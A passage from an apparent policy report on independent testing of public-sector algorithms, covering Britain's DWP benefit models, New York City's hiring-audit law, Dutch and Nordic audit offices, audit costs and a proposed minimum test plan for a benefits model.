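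That ruling gives public bodies a good legal reason to test the systems they buy. They can decide how to test them, and they don't have to publish the results or use an outside evaluator. DWP could argue that its fairness assessment shows due regard, although age was the only legally protected characteristic it measured. Someone who disagrees normally has three months to start a court case, often without the figures that would show whether it is worth bringing. The government's transparency register can't make up for the missing figures, because there is no penalty for failing to comply with it.

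Frontier developers have no equivalent duty in Britain. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). It also noted that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and that existing laws mostly apply when somebody uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers.

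The finding is right for benefit and credit scores but slightly too broad, since some medical software needs outside approval before it can go on sale. The committee also concluded that a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement, which weakens one of DWP's defences of the advances model. The committee wants a new law and a single regulator.

In Britain, money, staff and access seem to have mattered at least as much as the law in whether AI systems are tested. The AI Security Institute has tested many models that no British law required anyone to submit, while public bodies have published few tests despite having had a legal duty for 15 years.

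### Canada and New Zealand

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to fill in a questionnaire before using software to make or help make an administrative decision about someone. The questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels. The department must publish the result and test the system for unintended bias. Systems above the lowest level also need a peer review.

The directive covers software that only assists an official, so it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It requires more care where a mistake would do more harm. Its weakness is that the department answers the directive's questions itself and faces only internal consequences for wrong answers.

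New Zealand passed a law on automated welfare decisions in 2026. Even when the law allows a decision to be automated, someone still has to measure how often such decisions are wrong.

### New York City's audits that few employers published

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

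*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city defined this narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other factors. An employer whose recruiters look at a score along with a CV can decide that its tool is exempt, and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the outcome "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that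 is ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates who didn't know a tool was being used couldn't complain about it, and 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

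The main problem is enforcement rather than the size of the fines. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to about $546,500. But even a fine that large is unlikely to deter employers if the city almost never checks for violations.

Even an employer that complies may not learn much from the audit. It has to compare how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool picks good employees. An employer can sometimes rely on results from other companies that use the same tool. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool because of its audit results, so a tool that selected women half as often as men could stay in use, though the employer might be sued under other laws.

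The EU's database should avoid part of this problem, because providers that claim an exemption have to register. But New York requires an outside auditor, and the EU doesn't for hiring, benefits or credit. The American federal policy shares New York's weakness, because agencies can exempt their own systems, and it doesn't require an outside auditor either.

### Rules in force and rules to come

The rules now in force have probably widened the gap, at least in the EU. The Commission can demand nearly complete access to a frontier model today, while the specific duties for benefit and credit systems are still a year away. Older laws already apply to these systems. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily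 on it, which makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off. These laws protect individuals, but they don't make anyone responsible for routinely measuring error rates.

Upcoming rules should narrow the gap in what the public knows, but they will do less for independent testing. If the EU keeps to its dates, people will be able to look up many public systems and read a summary of the risks. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers, while most EU benefit systems will still need only the provider's own assessment. A benefit model already in use and left unchanged may not have to comply with the EU rules until 2 August 2030, four years after the Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers.

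## What closing the gap would take

Agencies can test their benefit models before the law requires it, but few have a reason to. For such tests to become routine, someone must be required to run them, testers must have the ability, data and money to do so, and bad results must have consequences.

### Who could require a test

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want whoever pays for a system to require an independent evaluation of it. They mainly address development banks and foundations, which fund many public systems in poorer countries, but the same terms would fit a purchase contract or a national budget. They ask funders to make five commitments:

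- Make independent evaluation a condition of the money, match its depth to the system's power over people, and include its cost in the deployment budget.
- Evaluate what happens to people, with help from local experts and the communities affected.
- Add AI risk to the checks that funders already make on grantees, vendors and programmes.
- Agree on publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress.
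- Spend on open tools and test sets that don't tie the field to one vendor.

About a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year that goes specifically to AI in international development, so a few decisions by these funders could affect many systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no funder among them that makes independent evaluation binding. The German development agency GIZ has tried a light version of this by funding their thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia. Project teams willingly shared code and data, but a team that followed every recommendation got no certificate, contract or further funding for doing so.

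A funder may want to hide the failure of a system it paid for, as the unreleased child-protection audit suggests, so the publication clause matters most. Medicine offers some evidence that such commitments work. Among large, publicly funded heart trials in the United States, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register their trials in advance. This is a before-and-after comparison, so registration may not explain all of the fall.

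The proposal fits DWP less well, because no outside funder stands behind its models. The Treasury would have to impose the condition.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that general laws in the United States already give agencies much of the duty they need to evaluate AI. Federal agencies must measure their performance, plan evaluations of important programmes and check the quality of what they buy. Ho and colleagues would apply these duties to AI at three levels. Every system would have yearly performance measures, vendors' contracts would require continuing quality checks, and the systems with the highest stakes would go through pilots or randomised trials. For government AI that affects people's rights or safety, they would also make unenforceable any contract terms that forbid testing. They describe a law school that nearly signed a licence with such a term,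 which barred any "test or review" of an AI product.

Colorado's labour department has done the most demanding level of evaluation, a randomised trial, on a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results looked better than in earlier periods, but the trial didn't show that it saved time. A department that relied on a staff survey would probably have credited the tool with savings that the trial didn't find.

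Ho and colleagues also supply the best evidence against relying on existing duties. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. Agencies that choose their own measures also tend to choose ones they will pass. The department reported that its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten every performance target, but the targets covered matters such as uptime and the value of drugs seized, not how often the system flagged the wrong person.

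Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, expect any measure to lose its value once people know it will be used to judge them. They recommend using several measures that constrain each other, having outsiders review them, and letting each one expire unless someone shows that it still works. An agency could still game such a scheme, but improving just one number would not be enough.

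The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to have a single regulator that could punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants advance approval to be required for AI that poses a high risk to human rights. The Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, has proposed a watchdog that could block deployments and require audits, including in the public sector (MLex, *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group*, 2026).

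But at least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, and they told the committee that new powers wouldn't be enough without more money and closer cooperation (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). An expert group in Norway preferred to leave enforcement to each sector's regulator, with a central coordinator to lend them AI expertise (Teknologirådet's *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway*). That would suit credit and medicine, where regulators know the field. No regulator supervises DWP's decisions as closely as financial regulators supervise lenders, so the Norwegian approach would do less for British benefit claimants, and a new body would add most there.

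### Who could do the testing

National audit offices are the strongest candidates for auditing public systems. They have a legal right to see departments' records, they report to parliament, and they don't depend on fees from the departments they audit.

The Dutch office has gone furthest. *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit* (Irrgang, 2021) describes the office's framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. The office then applied it to nine algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The agency responsible for identity data couldn't independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. The police didn't check their crime-forecasting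 system, CAS, for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

These findings mostly cover whether an agency controls its algorithm, and a citizen can't learn from them how often it is wrong. The office also can't order an agency to stop using an algorithm. It called the police's response to the audit particularly worrying, but NL Times didn't report that CAS would be discontinued until February 2026, nearly four years later.

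The Netherlands Court of Audit later surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations hadn't weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

Outsiders can find errors by checking the software itself, as a Dutch inspection did in 2026. The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec in about 44,000 cases a year to help estimate whether people would reoffend. Justice ministry inspectors found that in 2018 the service had swapped the formulas for convicted people and suspects. The system also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). It was wrong 20% of the time, mostly by making the risk look too low. Researchers had warned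 the ministry in 2020 that the algorithm's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling, but the swapped formulas stayed in use. Recalculating a few scores by hand would probably have revealed the swap.

Other audit offices have mostly examined how governments manage AI or discrimination. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* found that agencies followed ethical principles to varying degrees. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies' decisions, whether or not software was involved. It found that the agencies trained their staff in equal treatment but seldom analysed where discrimination might occur.

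Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examined the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) advances model as part of its wider work on fraud and reported some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The NAO found that DWP had one machine-learning model in use and four in development or testing in October 2025. A small team could audit all five within a couple of years.

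The main obstacle is a shortage of AI experts. Twelve European audit offices compared their governments' readiness for AI and found this shortage in every country (EUROSAI, *Parallel Audit on AI*, 2026). The offices will have to compete for the same experts, but an audit of a benefit model needs few of them, and audit offices already employ people who can read a department's files.

Governments could also widen the remit of their AI institutes. The American standards agency NIST, which houses the US testing office, has tried something similar in a programme called ARIA. Its pilot tested seven applications from five organisations, with 51 people trying to make them fail and 19 using them more normally. Expert reviewers and testers often disagreed about how serious the problems were, so either method alone would have missed something. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence of a second round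 since the testing office narrowed its focus to national security.

Auditing hundreds of benefit and hospital systems would probably distract an institute from work that nobody else can do. The institute also has no right to see the case files. It would make better use of its skills by having a small team develop test methods and lend specialists to audit offices.

Private firms would still have to do much of the work, and they would need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes accreditation for firms that audit frontier developers and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Auditors of public systems need the same rules, perhaps even more than frontier auditors do, because a firm may have only two or three agencies as customers and can't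 risk annoying them.

How auditors are paid matters too. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and others in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. A finance ministry could similarly choose the auditors for all departments and pay them from one fund.

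### Outcome records and group data

An auditor can't test decisions that nobody recorded. Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that developers have no incentive to collect data on what happened to people, and that deployers often can't collect it. For each case, an agency should record the score, the model version, the employee's decision, the result of any appeal and the date of each step. Routine random checks would supply the results that these records lack.

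Data on ethnicity and similar characteristics are harder to get. In the Latin American child-protection system, the developers left indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. The Swedish audit office found that agencies were unsure which methods data protection law allowed, so some had barely begun to look. It advised them to work out what they could do with and without personal data.

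Many people will reasonably fear a government list of who belongs to which ethnic group, given the Dutch tax authority's records of dual nationality. One way to reduce the danger is to have a national statistics office hold the group data instead of the agency. The office would receive case numbers and outcomes from the agency and return only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals, so fraud investigators would never see anyone's ethnicity. People would still have to trust the statistics office, but most countries already trust theirs with the census.

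### What it would cost

Few auditors publish their prices. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their audits as small engagements on "modest budgets" and give no figures.

The European Commission published an estimate of compliance costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Human oversight would cost the deployer another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of a quality management system, which a supporting study put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has to build one from scratch.

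Compliance costs cover the provider's own paperwork, controls and checks. An audit costs extra because an outsider has to find out how the system performs on real cases. A provider could pay the full cost of compliance without anyone assessing that performance.

The table shows roughly what it would cost to test all 234 recorded public-sector algorithms in Latin America. It assumes that an audit takes three people 12 weeks at £700 a day each, that a random check costs the £270 that DWP paid a contractor per case review, and that a euro is worth 85p.

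| Cost | Per system | 234 systems | Compared with the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compliance and verification | €9,000–€14,500 | £1.8–£2.9 million | 3–4% |
| Outside audit | £126,000 | £29.5 million | 45% |
| 1,000 random case checks | £270,000 | £63.2 million | 96% |

Audits and random checks would together cost about £93 million. If each system had them every three years, they would cost £31 million a year, a little under half the institute's budget. The audits alone would occupy about 64 people full-time.

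The total depends on an uncertain count of systems. It could be lower because British prices are high for Latin America and because a hospital that already records what happens to its patients doesn't need the random checks. The calculation suggests that most of the money would go on finding out the right answers, which is a good reason to use samples that agencies already collect.

An audit and 1,000 random checks for each of DWP's five models would cost about £2 million a year. The government has set aside £6.7 billion for DWP's work on fraud and error over nine years, and the audits and checks would use about 0.3% of that over the same period.

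However, a yearly test at these prices would use up more than a quarter of the £4.4 million that the advances model saved over three years. DWP could reduce the cost by using its annual fraud and error sample, or by testing less often once the results are steady. If a model doesn't save enough to cover the cost of finding out whom it harms, the savings probably don't justify running it.

Agencies rarely set aside money for evaluation. In 2017 a US commission recommended letting them reserve a small share of their programme budgets for it, and a campaign group later suggested 1%, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation. DWP spent £10.6 billion on services and running costs in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*,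 so 1% would be £106 million a year. That would be far more than is needed to test algorithms, but it could also pay for testing DWP's other policies.

### What should happen after a bad result

Audit results should be published by default, except for details that would help fraudsters. An auditor could give the agency a couple of months to fix a security flaw before publishing it, as security researchers do for software vendors. The agency shouldn't be able to extend that period by itself.

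Somebody also needs the power to suspend a system. The Dutch probation service stopped using its algorithms after the inspectors' report, but a less cooperative agency might have carried on. Suspension has drawbacks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An agency therefore needs a fallback ready before it launches a model.

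Regulators should finish investigating a system even if the agency using it switches it off. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had used a model since 2013 to choose which parents to check for fraud. Journalists reported in November 2024 that it wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency withdrew the model during the inspection. The authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. Withdrawing the model protected future claimants, but people flagged over the previous 12 years never got a ruling on whether flagging them was lawful.

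People harmed by a system also need a way to seek redress. *Written evidence* that the Joint Committee received in April 2026 proposes a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination, which would require the organisation to show that it hadn't discriminated (*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026)). Agencies might object that they would have to defend against many weak claims. British equality law already has a compromise, in which the burden shifts once a claimant shows facts from which a court could infer discrimination. Claimants seldom have such facts about a model, but published results for each group would often provide them.

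Complaints will never be enough, because people rarely know how an agency treated anyone else. The Swedish audit office found that no agency had faced consequences because of a complaint to the country's equality ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in the agency's decisions. When a system does badly on a test, the agency should search its own records for the people affected, reopen their cases and write to them.

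### Can an audit make a bad system look acceptable?

Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made this objection in a satirical 2019 paper, *A Mulching Proposal*. They imagined a company that uses an algorithm to select elderly people and grind them into food. The company makes its algorithm fair, accountable and transparent, but still kills people.

Real cases give the objection some weight. Eticas found that the child-protection model mostly detected poverty, but still recommended ways to improve and explain it. As far as the auditors know, the system is still in use. An official who wanted to keep it could truthfully say that independent experts had audited it. Amnesty International, by contrast, called for the Swedish agency to stop using its model immediately, without waiting for further measurement.

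Refusing to audit wouldn't have stopped these systems either. The examinations in Buenos Aires gave a judge evidence of unlawful searches, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its own trial went badly. People who oppose a system on principle can cite its error rates without accepting that a lower rate would make the system right.

The danger is greatest when the audit asks only how to improve the system. Auditors should also ask whether the agency is acting lawfully and whether the system does better than a simpler process or none at all, and they should be free to recommend abolishing it. They should publish their findings without a certificate or seal, since a pass on "basic requirements" can easily be mistaken for approval. Some questions, such as whether a state should score children at all, belong to a legislature, and auditors should say so and leave them open.

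### A minimum test plan for one benefits model

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and a model flags 5,000 of them for an employee to check before payment. The table sets out the least the agency should do. The exact limits are illustrative, and the agency should publish its own before launch so that it can't choose them to fit the results.

| What to measure | How often | Who does it | Result that stops the model |
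|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, and whether the software calculates 50 sample scores correctly | Before launch and after each change | Outside auditor, with a lawyer | An action the law doesn't allow, or a wrong score nobody can explain |
| Precision, compared with a short list of simple rules | Before launch, then every six months | Agency statisticians outside the fraud team | The model does no better than the rules |
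| Detection rate, using 1,000 random checks of unflagged claims | Every year | The same statisticians; the auditor repeats 100 checks | The whole margin of error is below the rate promised at launch |
| Wrong flags, and precision just above the threshold, for each group | Every year | Statistics office | A group has over 1.25 times as many wrong flags per correct claim and lower precision, and chance can't explain either |
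| 200 refusals and 200 approvals, re-examined without the score or first decision | Every six months | Outside auditor | 20 or more of the refusals were wrong |
| Delays to correct claims | Every week | Agency | More than 1% of flagged people with correct claims wait over five working days |

The agency should interpret the random checks carefully, because they may find only a few errors. Suppose 1,500 of the 5,000 flagged claims prove to be incorrect, and the agency finds 20 errors in 1,000 random checks of the other 95,000 claims. That suggests the model missed about 1,900 incorrect claims, so its detection rate is about 44%. Because this estimate relies on only 20 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%. The agency couldn't yet conclude that the model had failed if it had promised a rate of 50%, but it should stop if it had promised 60%.

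The group test uses two measures because one alone can mislead, as with DWP's ratios. When both show a problem, the agency has little justification for continuing.

A finance ministry should appoint and pay the auditor, and the national audit office should review the whole plan every three years. A named official outside the fraud team should be required to switch the model off when a result crosses a limit, and a regulator should be able to intervene if that official doesn't. Permission to use the model should lapse after two years unless the agency can show that the tests still measure what matters.

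Once the model is off, staff go back to the simple rules and random checks. They pay any claim that has already waited more than five working days, unless they have evidence against it, and reopen the refusals that the fault may have affected.
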